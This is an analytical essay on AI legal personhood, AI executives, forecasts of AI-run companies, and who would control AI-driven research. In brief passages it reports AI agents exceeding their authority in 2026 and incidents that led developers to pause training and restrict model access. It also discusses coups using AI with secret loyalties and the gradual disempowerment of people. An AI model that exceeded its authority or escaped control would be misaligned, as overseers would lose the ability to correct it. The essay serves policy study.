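Delaware also has a financial interest. Fees and taxes from companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Spotlight Delaware quotes Patibanda-Sanchez as saying that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". This is the incentive LoPucki warned about. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) reports that state representative Frank Burns believes the shield is meant to attract this money and would encourage companies to use riskier models. In October James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, demanded the state's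 documents on the plan.

Legislators had not introduced the bill by late November 2026. They return in January, and the bill would need votes from three fifths of the members of each house to pass.

### States that would forbid it

Other states are moving in the opposite direction. In March 2026 a Missouri Senate committee heard testimony on a bill that would bar AI from owning property, counting as a person, or serving as a company's manager or director. KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) reports that the bill would hold the AI's owner or user responsible for any harm the AI causes. The state's chamber of commerce objected that unclear definitions would invite lawsuits.

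Oklahoma representative Cody Maynard proposed a ban on AI personhood, mainly to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) lists Idaho, Utah, Washington and South Carolina among the other states that have passed or considered similar laws. A Kentucky lawmaker wants to stop people from escaping criminal responsibility by using AI, according to Buczek's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (2026).

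These bills mostly confirm what courts would probably decide anyway, but Missouri's bill would also settle the doubt about LLC managers. That bill might not keep out an AIC formed in Delaware, because American courts usually apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal management.

The closest recent ruling is *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), in which a federal appeals court held that an AI can't be the author of a work under American copyright law. The court relied partly on provisions that make sense only for people, such as those that base a copyright's length on the author's lifetime. A court could reason the same way about company officers, since the corporate statute provides for their resignation or death.

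The case against legal personhood for AI goes beyond company law. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that granting it to today's most advanced AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous, and they recommend that natural persons keep control.

### AI systems with grand titles

Several organisations have announced AI executives or board members anyway. In most cases, people kept the power.

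| System and organisation | Announced role | Power it seems to have had |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL, Deep Knowledge Ventures (Hong Kong, 2014) | Board member | Observer in practice, with an informal veto on investments |
| Tang Yu, NetDragon (China, 2022) | Rotating chief executive of a subsidiary | No publicly documented independent decisions |
| Mika, Dictador (Poland, 2022) | Chief executive | Helped find clients and choose artists, while people made the major decisions |
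| Aiden Insight, International Holding Company (Abu Dhabi, 2024) | Board observer | Advice without a vote |
| SKAI, Samruk-Kazyna (Kazakhstan, 2025) | Voting board member | One vote, according to the fund |
| Diella, Albanian government (2025) | Minister for public procurement | The prime minister remained responsible |

Two management professors writing in Stuff call the NetDragon and Dictador appointments "probably publicity stunts". This seems right, because neither company has published a record of decisions showing its AI overruling a human manager.

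Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, went further by announcing that SKAI could vote. A single vote changes the result only when the other members are almost evenly split, so the fund would have to publish how SKAI and the other members voted to show that SKAI's vote had changed a result. It is also unclear whether a court would count that vote if someone challenged a close decision.

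Diella began as a virtual assistant on the Albanian government's website. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a minister who would make public tenders free of corruption. The appointment decree made Rama responsible for creating and running Diella, so it was a minister in title only, with a human holding the office.

VITAL, the oldest of these systems, may have had the most influence. It analysed data on biotechnology companies. Hong Kong law did not recognise it as a director, but the firm's managing partner said the human directors had agreed not to invest in a company unless VITAL supported the investment. A Delaware board could do the same today, as long as its human directors still voted and used their own judgement.

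## Forecasts of AI chief executives

Companies have given AI systems the title of chief executive while people kept control. A forecast of an AI chief executive is therefore hard to judge without knowing how much the system would decide and how large the company would be. Most of the famous forecasts leave out at least one of these details, and many give no date.

### What people have predicted

In April 2017 Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, told a meeting of entrepreneurs that in 30 years *Time* magazine's best chief executive of the year "very likely will be a robot", according to the State Library of Queensland's *Alibaba founder Jack Ma* (2017). He said that a robot remembers better, counts faster and doesn't get angry with competitors. All of this was already true of computers in 2017, so it doesn't support 2047 as the date. Chief Executive's *Human CEOs Could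 be out of the Job by 2047* raised the possibility that Ma was not entirely serious.

A few days before he briefly led OpenAI in November 2023, Emmett Shear wrote that most of a chief executive's job was "very automatable", including communication, spotting problems, identifying talent and giving feedback. But he thought people would still have to make the occasional key decision, so AI could not truly replace the chief executive. In July 2023, the economist Anton Korinek went further, predicting that it would be possible to automate everything chief executives do, though only "in the long run". *Emmett Shear, OpenAI’s 3rd chief executive in 3 days* (Williams, 2023) reports both forecasts and cites a study that placed chief executives in the top 12% of more than 800 occupations that generative AI could significantly change or eliminate. The ranking doesn't separate jobs that AI would change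 from jobs it would eliminate, so it is consistent with either forecast.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the economist Tyler Cowen that it would be "shame on me" if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler, November 2025). When Cowen suggested that AI might run only parts of the company, Altman replied that it should eventually run "the whole thing", but the only date he gave was "someday". He did predict that AI would run 85% of a significant OpenAI division within a "small single-digit number of years". He also imagined staying on as the company's public face while an AI made the decisions.

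In February 2026 Altman told a summit in New Delhi that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would "at some point on its development curve" run a major company better than any executive could. He added that early versions might be only a couple of years away. *Sam Altman says not even the CEO’s job is safe from AI* (Angelo, 2026) treats this as a forecast that AI will soon outperform chief executives, but Altman did not say that the early versions could do the job.

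Other executives are building AI to help with their own work. Mark Zuckerberg is developing an agent to assist him as head of Meta, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Fortune (2026). So far the agent acts as an adviser, retrieving answers that he would otherwise have to get through several layers of staff, according to Free Press Journal's *Mark Zuckerberg Builds An AI Agent CEO To Help Him Run Meta*, which relies on one unnamed person. Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the Chinese company 01.AI, has a system that summarises meetings he missed and a "promise ledger" that tracks whether managers do what they said they would, according to Huxiu's *21世纪最伟大的CEO，会是一个AI吗？* (2026). The article also reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, considers AI a tool that will always need people in charge and finds the idea of AI fully running a company far-fetched.

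Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made a more limited forecast in October 2026. He expects AI assistants to monitor projects and flag problems for the chief executive, which could let a company of 10,000 employees do without "a couple of thousand people", mostly in coordination. He says people would still lead teams and deal with regulators (Hindustan Times' *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt says AI could leave companies needing*). Michael Ioffe, who runs the start-up Arist, expects that within a few years AI agents will recommend most big corporate changes, including product launches and layoffs, but executives will still make the final decisions (NDTV's *AI तय करेगा कि किसे नौकरी से निकालना है*).

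Many of these people gain from being believed. Arist sells the agents that Ioffe describes. Landymore, in *Sam Altman Says That in a Few Years, a Whole Company Could*, notes that Altman's promises have helped OpenAI reach a valuation of hundreds of billions of dollars while it loses billions every quarter. Sceptics can have a commercial interest too. Microsoft sells AI to companies whose executives might be less willing to buy it if they thought it would replace them. The consultancy McKinsey, which advises executives, argues that "executive AI" should strengthen their judgement rather than replace it. Its evidence includes a company whose chief executive had attended 1,800 meetings in a year, nearly 500 of which ended without a decision. According to Asianet Newsable's *McKinsey Report Explores How Executive AI Can Enhance CEO Decisions*, 30% more decisions were ready for approval at their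 first presentation after the company adopted such a system. This is weak evidence that the AI was responsible, because it comes from one company with no comparison group.

### A forecast with fixed thresholds

On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, will_aldred (2024) asks when an AI chief executive will first openly run a listed company worth more than $1 billion, and when one will run a company worth more than $1 trillion. In September 2025, the forecasts were August 2050 for the $1 billion company and June 2065 for the $1 trillion company.

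These dates deserve little weight. Only 18 people had made a forecast, compared with about 1,700 by June 2026 on a Metaculus question about when "weakly general" AI will appear. The forecasts are also very spread out. An earlier Metaculus forecast for one of the two thresholds put the middle half of the probability between May 2034 and November 2091, with a 21% chance that no such company would exist before 2100. It also gave about a 7% chance that one would exist before January 2025, less than ten months after the question opened. That seems far too high and suggests that some forecasters had not thought very hard about the question.

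The company must also be openly run by AI, so one whose human chief executive approves whatever an AI recommends would not count. AI could therefore be making most of the decisions at large companies long before this question resolves.

### Why the dates are so far apart

Sorted by what AI would have to do, the forecasts conflict much less than they first seem to.

| What AI would do | Forecaster | Date |
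|---|---|---|
| Recommend most big changes, while people decide | Ioffe (2026) | Within a few years |
| Do most executive tasks, but not the key decisions | Shear (2023) | None |
| Run 85% of a significant OpenAI division | Altman (2025) | Within a few years |
| Be able to do everything a chief executive does | Korinek (2023) | "In the long run" |
| Run all of OpenAI | Altman (2025) | "Someday" |
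| Be named the year's best chief executive | Ma (2017) | 2047 |
| Openly run a company worth $1 billion | Metaculus (2025) | August 2050 |
| Openly run a company worth $1 trillion | Metaculus (2025) | June 2065 |

Altman's forecasts are mainly about what AI will be able to do, while the Metaculus question is about what a company will publicly let it do. Altman told Cowen that it might take "much longer" for people to become comfortable with an AI in charge, because they trust other people more even when they shouldn't. If AI could do the job by 2030 and boards took another 20 years to accept it, Altman and the Metaculus forecasters would both be right. Boards would also need the law to allow an AI chief executive, and it is doubtful at best that current law does.

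Sundar Pichai, who heads Google's parent company, thinks a chief executive's work may be among the easiest for AI to do, Huxiu reports. This need not conflict with Nadella's view, because Pichai was talking about the work and Nadella about the whole company, and Shear held a version of both views. Nadella does disagree with Altman, who expects AI to run everything eventually, while Nadella expects people always to be in charge.

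Even the lower thresholds are vague. Altman did not say what his 85% would measure. Suppose an AI in a customer support division decides 10,000 refund requests a month, while people make 20 decisions about policy, budgets and staff. The AI would make 99.8% of the decisions by number, but people would still run the division.

An AI needs far fewer people's consent to run a small firm than a large one. The owner of a private business can quickly hand over its decisions, whereas a listed company has a board, many shareholders and lenders who might object. The first AI-run firm to succeed will therefore probably be small, and growing it would take time. Skyfall AI planned to start with a business costing up to $1 million. If a $1 million business doubled in value every year, it would take ten years to pass $1 billion. Appointing an AI at a large company would avoid that wait, but the company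 would have much more to lose.

### The billion-dollar company with two employees

A related prediction is that AI will let a few people run a billion-dollar company. In 2024 Altman predicted a one-person business worth $1 billion. Dario Amodei, asked when it would happen, said 2026, according to Analytics Drift. In the 2025 interview, Cowen forecast billion-dollar companies run by two or three people with AI within two and a half years, or by about April 2028. Altman agreed, and thought the AI could do it sooner.

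The best-known candidate is Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online. The Star's *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother) build a US$1.8 billion* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article, reports that Matthew Gallagher started it from his house in Los Angeles with $20,000 and more than a dozen AI tools, which wrote the code and website text, made the adverts and answered customers. Medvi took in $401 million in 2025, its first full year, with a profit of $65 million. Its only employee besides Gallagher is his brother. Hims & Hers, an established competitor, had 2,442 employees and $2.4 billion in sales, or about $1 million per employee, compared with $200 million for each of the Gallaghers. Altman said he appeared to have won a bet with other technology executives about when such a company would emerge.

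The $1.8 billion, however, is a projection of Medvi's sales for 2026. The company has raised no outside money and has no official valuation. A buyer would have to pay more than 15 times its 2025 profit to value it at $1 billion.

The headcount is more misleading. Two outside companies, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, supply the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and legal compliance. They also took over customer calls after the chatbot had sent more than 1,000 of them to Gallagher's phone. Medvi also pays two contract engineers, a law firm, an accounting firm and media agencies. It had 250,000 customers by the end of 2025. If a doctor spent ten minutes on each customer, that would take about 42,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 20 full-time doctors, none of whom would appear in Medvi's headcount.

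Some of the sales may also owe more to deception than to efficiency. The *Times* article mentions before-and-after photos taken from the web with the faces changed. Mediaweek's *AI could make MEDVi $1b in sales* reports that some doctors shown on the website did not exist or did not know that Medvi was using their identities. Keeler (2026), in *The MEDVi Files*, describes lawsuits that connect Medvi with OpenLoop and a network of affiliate marketers, whom a count of employees also leaves out. Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam* calls most of the story "utter nonsense". The sales figure is probably the most reliable part, since the *Times* checked revenue and profit against the company's financial records.

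Medvi shows that one person with AI tools can build a large sales operation very quickly, at least when other companies supply everything else. This fits Coase's theory, in which firms shrink when it becomes cheaper to buy work from outside. But Medvi is a single case, which became famous because it was so unusual. Gallagher also makes the decisions himself, so it is not an AI-run firm. He says he works almost whenever he isn't sleeping, showering or with his children.

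### What would probably happen first

If AI chief executives are coming, there should be signs well before one leads a large listed company. An early sign would be audited accounts showing that a small AI-run firm had made a profit for several years. The firm would also have to publish a record of who made its decisions, because the accounts would not show whether the AI or a human owner had run it.

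Insurers' terms would be even better evidence, because an insurer loses money if it is too optimistic. An insurer that charges a firm $40,000 a year to cover a $1 million mistake by its AI agent must expect such a mistake less than once every 25 years, because at that rate the premiums would only just cover the claims. If insurers charged about the same for AI managers as for human ones, that would be stronger evidence of the agents' reliability than any prediction from a company that sells them. If insurers refused to offer cover at any reasonable price, that would be a bad sign.

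Boards of large companies would also have to hand over specific decisions formally, with a spending limit and a named person who could take the authority back. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports a survey of more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs, in which 49% of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions people should continue to make. The survey came from Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards, so it may overstate the interest. Even the company's chief executive, Pippa Begg, calls giving AI a formal vote "a dangerous leap".

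In April 2026, Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100 index of large British companies to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. It reportedly uses the agent to plan agendas and do analysis before meetings. Samruk-Kazyna, the Kazakh fund that gave its AI board member a vote, says the system voted on every item at its first meeting. Kazakhstan's financial regulator says the appointment breaks national law, and the fund now describes it as a pilot.

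## Who would control AI-driven research and AI-run firms

When an organisation gives an AI system a vote or lets one run a shop, someone still supplies the system, writes its instructions and decides when to switch it off. As AI takes on more research and management, authority could move in three ways: from many firms to the few companies that develop the best AI, from employees to owners and top managers, and from people to the AI systems themselves. One of these shifts can happen without the others, although people often discuss them as a single loss of control. For example, a shopkeeper who replaces her staff with a model she downloaded for free gains power over her own business without depending on any AI company.

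### From many firms to a few AI developers

A firm that rents an AI manager, or a laboratory that rents AI researchers, depends on the company that owns the model. That company can raise its prices, change the model or refuse to serve a customer. This does little harm while customers can easily switch providers, but switching could get harder.

The most obvious reason is cost. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023, and that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. When chips are scarce, a developer has to divide them between its customers and its own researchers.

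Developers can also withhold their best models from the public. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners, such as big technology companies and banks, and added another 150 organisations in June. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts came from a model it had not released. There can be good reasons to restrict access, since a model that finds security flaws is also useful to attackers. But outsiders then have to guess how much such models speed up a developer's own work. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from early 2026, predicts that AI research will be automated "almost entirely behind closed doors", while each leading laboratory's effective workforce grows from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI.

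An early lead might then compound, because of the feedback loop in AI research. How much the lead is worth depends on its length and on how fast the field moves:

advantage = g^t

where g is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, t is the lead in years, and the advantage is how much more the leader gets out of the same chips. Hyperdimensional starts from Amodei's estimate that human-led research makes a laboratory about four times as efficient each year (other estimates are nearer three), then considers how much AI researchers might add.

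| Effect of AI researchers | Yearly gain | Advantage from a four-month lead | Advantage from a one-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4-fold | 1.6 | 4 |
| Small | 4.8-fold | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Large | 8-fold | 2.0 | 8 |
| Extreme | 40-fold | 3.4 | 40 |

Even in the extreme case, which Hyperdimensional considers unlikely, a rival four months behind could make up the difference with three and a half times as many chips. The lead becomes overwhelming only if it also gets longer. That could happen if private AI researchers produced most of the progress, because rivals would not have them.

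So far, competition among AI developers looks strong. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, the best models that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta released between February and April scored within about four points of each other on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the uncertainty in each score was larger than that gap.

Customers can also use open-weight models, which anyone with enough chips can download and run. Epoch AI found that since January the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months before, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 three days later. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months and 7 points, so the gap has widened slightly.

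The four-month estimate may understate the lag. An eight-point gap also separates GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Interconnects gives a range of roughly three to seven months on the same index, but warns that tests like these run every model in the same simple set-up, without the software that its developer trained it to use. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October. These comparisons also leave out models that developers are using privately before release. If a developer works with a model for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after that, anyone relying on open weights is seven months behind the developer's own researchers.

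Concentrated control of AI is a more serious worry for AI-driven research than for most AI-run businesses. Most businesses lose little by using an older model, which is good enough for a bakery to price its bread. Older capabilities also quickly get cheaper. If efficiency improves fourfold each year, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1.6 million in three years. Users can also benefit a lot from a model they don't control, as less advantaged scientists seem to have done with AI help in writing. But in research, a few months can decide who makes a discovery first, and a university that can afford to run 100 copies of an open-weight model has little chance against a developer running 100,000 copies of a better one.

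### From employees to owners and top managers

People who are given orders can refuse them, leak them or go on strike. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that leaders have always needed the cooperation of many people, and that AI able to replace soldiers, officials and engineers would remove this check. They are writing about the seizure of a state, and they worry about AI systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties built in, and a few people having sole access to the most capable models. The same mechanism applies inside a company, though the stakes are usually lower. For example, a chief executive who wants to falsify the accounts needs accountants who will go along with it.

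If each employee independently has a 1% chance of refusing a wrongful order, the chance that at least one refuses is 99% among 500 people and 5% among five.

People don't decide independently. Five hundred employees who all fear the same boss may behave almost like one person, so the large department may give much less protection than 99% suggests. But one refusal may also encourage others, which would make the number of employees matter more. A refusal doesn't always stop the order, because the boss can ask someone else, but it does at least create a witness.

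There is little direct evidence that companies use AI to avoid their employees' objections. Medvi, an online drug seller with a staff of only two, shows how few employees might be left to object, although its contractors and suppliers could also do so. Employees don't always restrain a company's leader. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days.

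Employees also have power because production stops without them, but a strike would cost an owner very little if AI could do the strikers' work. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) put labour's share of American output at around 60% for more than a century. They expect workers to stop receiving most of this income if AI replaces their labour, and unions to lose leverage once employers have an alternative to human workers.

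The best reply is that a developer can train AI to refuse wrongful orders and keep a record of them, which could make it a much stronger check than human staff. A model that refuses 95% of wrongful orders does as well as about 300 employees who each refuse 1% of them. It has no income to lose by refusing, and a complete log of its instructions would be better evidence than most whistleblowers can offer.

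But copies of a model share the same errors, so an order that gets past one probably gets past all of them. An owner can also rephrase the order until the model accepts it, or switch to a more obedient model much faster than a firm could replace 500 accountants. Open-weight models make this easier, because whoever runs one can retrain it to stop refusing. So although open-weight models protect firms from a few powerful developers, they could weaken the protection against a firm's own managers. Logs also offer less protection if the person giving the orders can delete them. Directors who knowingly ignore warnings can already be liable, but that helps only if an employee or an AI model still warns them.

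Managers still need their staff, as the AI-run shop and café showed, so the loss of this check is mainly a possibility for firms with much more reliable agents.

### From people to AI systems

Owners and managers could lose authority as well. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, and less visibly because firms need workers, governments need taxpayers, and armies need soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that depends on wage taxes has a reason to educate its citizens and keep them reasonably content. States that depend on oil revenue need their citizens less and often pay less attention to them. If taxes on AI profits replaced wage taxes, other states might also pay less attention to their citizens.

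Kulveit and colleagues use the term "gradual disempowerment" for the process by which people could lose control of the economy to AI systems. In the milder version, people may be richer than ever but decide less and less. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities. Companies' AI agents exceeded their authority several times in 2026, but the economy could drift away from what people want even if every agent did exactly what its firm wanted.

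Competition is supposed to drive the process. Suppose a wholesaler earns a 3% profit on sales and spends another 2% of sales on people who check its AI's decisions. A rival that drops the checks can cut its prices by 2% and still earn about as much. If the wholesaler matches those prices but keeps the checks, its profit falls to about 1%.

This holds only if the checks prevent losses worth less than 2% of sales. Judging by the trials so far, those losses would often be larger, and a firm that dropped the checks would hurt itself. The danger is greater when mistakes hurt outsiders. If unchecked decisions cost the firm 1% of its sales and the public 5%, the firm gains by dropping the checks, although society as a whole loses.

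The change might also be sudden. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of how firms combine people and machines, describes two cases. In the first, firms employ both and reduce the human share smoothly as AI improves. In the second, every firm is already either all human or all machine, and the human firms all disappear at once when machine production becomes cheaper. Statistics from the second kind of industry might look reassuring until shortly before the human firms disappeared, because none of them would have been cutting staff.

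Humans could lose the ability to check AI-driven research if too few scientists are trained to do it. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over, even before it does. A laboratory that gives its junior work to AI agents trains fewer junior scientists, and 15 years later it has fewer senior scientists who can tell whether the agents are right. Hao and colleagues found fewer junior scientists on papers that used AI, though that could also reflect which laboratories adopt it.

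People still seem to make the most important decisions in AI research. A researcher with a new idea may spend months recruiting colleagues and persuading managers to allocate computing power to it. Hyperdimensional expects that, as long as computing power is scarce, its allocation will remain a matter of bureaucracy and office politics, which are harder to automate than coding.

#### Whether people would let it happen

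In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios assume technology develops by its own logic and society merely adjusts. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback between the economy, culture and the state, but in Jedlička's view all of it runs towards greater risk. He thinks they leave out people who organise against AI, governments that change course, and countries that adopt it at different speeds. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

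There is already some resistance of this kind. Local opposition has led to the cancellation of American data centres, and several states have moved to forbid legal personhood for AI. Kulveit and colleagues foresaw resistance, but they expect companies that profit from replacing people to spend money on changing laws and public opinion, which would bring in more money to spend the same way. Neither side has shown which force is stronger. Jedlička's alternative still involves major social conflict, and he thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause a rupture before the technology arrives.

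A deeper objection is that if AI systems do what their owners want, it is hard to see how the owners would lose control, since they have every reason to notice if they were losing it and could ask AI to help them keep it. Power would then be concentrated among people, and the third change would not be separate from the other two. Supporters of gradual disempowerment can point to the British king, in whose name officials still collect taxes although he has almost no say in how the government spends them. But earlier kings could see their power being taken, much of it through wars, executions and the threat of revolution.

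This objection is persuasive for a single owner who pays attention, but weaker for a large company or a government, where no one person is the owner and each handover makes the next harder to reverse. A board can formally dismiss its AI manager at any time, but it probably won't if nobody left in the firm knows the suppliers or understands the accounts.

### Who sets the pace of research

So far the heads of a few companies have decided how fast AI research should go. In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until the 28th, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. After another incident in September, OpenAI stopped using its most capable models for further work that involved tools, and Reuters reported that the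 company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October.

These pauses show that managers can slow down when they want to. But they came after something had gone wrong, and the companies themselves decided what to stop and when to restart. GPT-5.5 came out only a week after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and scored two ECI points higher, so a company that paused alone for a month or two could easily fall behind its competitors.

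In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed three steps to deal with this: independent evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first unilaterally, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. The other two steps need competitors and governments to agree. Mark Zuckerberg implied soon afterwards that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

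Employees have also tried to influence the decision, in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They have leverage because the companies still can't do the research without them. If agents take over more of the work, a similar letter in a few years might have much less effect.

The American government has mostly relied on voluntary measures. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary review of the most advanced models before their release. PPC Land notes that this came 17 months after President Trump revoked his predecessor's order, which had placed requirements on developers. In late September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on what he calls "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is also voluntary and provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White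 House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account of what they agreed:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
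- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls. An independent committee of its board "will aim" to have met to review compliance.

These milestones are more specific than the accord's original promises, and outsiders will at least be able to see whether a company has named an auditor. But each company hires its own auditor, and none of the milestones limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

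### Comparing the remedies

**Wider ownership** could give people some of the income that AI may move from wages to profits, through a public fund that owns shares in AI companies. The fund's stake would have to be large to pay people much. If it owned 10% of companies with total profits of $1 trillion a year, and paid out everything it received, each of 340 million Americans would get about $290 a year. Income from shares is also less secure than a wage in one respect. Someone who loses their savings can still work, but someone who lives on dividends from AI depends entirely on the state to protect or replace their property. Owning a tiny part of a company also gives a person almost no say in what it does, so wider ownership would spread profits but do little to spread control, unless the fund voted its shares and answered to the public for how it voted.

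**Shared access to models** addresses the concentration of power more directly, since several rival groups with equally good AI can check each other. Adding 150 organisations to a list of trusted partners spreads a capability more widely, but it also strengthens already powerful groups if most of those added are big technology companies and banks. Independent laboratories would also need computing power, because permission to use a model is little use to a university that can't pay to run it.

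Sharing models risks misuse, especially when they are good at hacking. If open-weight models reach the same level six or seven months later, a developer that restricts access gives others about half a year to repair their software. A sensible compromise might be to restrict a new model briefly and publish the date when wider access will begin.

Required human sign-off would slow the transfer of authority to AI systems, but it can easily become a formality. A manager who must approve 500 decisions in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. Sign-off works better for a few decisions that are large or hard to reverse, such as starting a huge training run, dismissing someone or changing the rules for when a model refuses orders. Changes to those rules should have at least one signatory whom the chief executive can't dismiss, because the chief executive's approval alone is no protection.

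A company can also test whether its approvers are a real check on the AI. It could slip 50 deliberately bad proposals into the queue over a month. If the approver rejects only five of them, rather than 45, the AI is in effect making the decisions. The company could also have people make the decisions without the AI for a week each year, to see whether they still can. Both tests cost money, so a firm under competitive pressure may skip them unless its rivals have to run them too.

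**Outside evaluators** have no decision rights, but the other remedies depend on what they can find out. Nobody can judge whether access is fair without knowing which models a developer keeps private, or regulate the pace of research without knowing what the pace is. METR's study of Anthropic showed both the promise and the main weakness of outside evaluation, because METR saw confidential evidence but Anthropic could keep it out of the published report. To protect a company's legitimate secrets, an evaluator could give the full report to a regulator and publish a version that omits them. It would also help if someone other than the company chose and paid the evaluator, because people would have less reason to distrust the findings.

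These remedies might keep particular companies and managers in check, but it is much less clear whether they could stop gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues propose some ways to slow it, but say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing it. They also say that making each AI system do what its designer intends would not be enough. Evaluators could at least measure whether it is happening by recording how many decisions of each kind people still make and how often they overrule the AI. The auditors that the six companies have promised to hire by 31 December could start collecting those figures, although the milestones don't require it.
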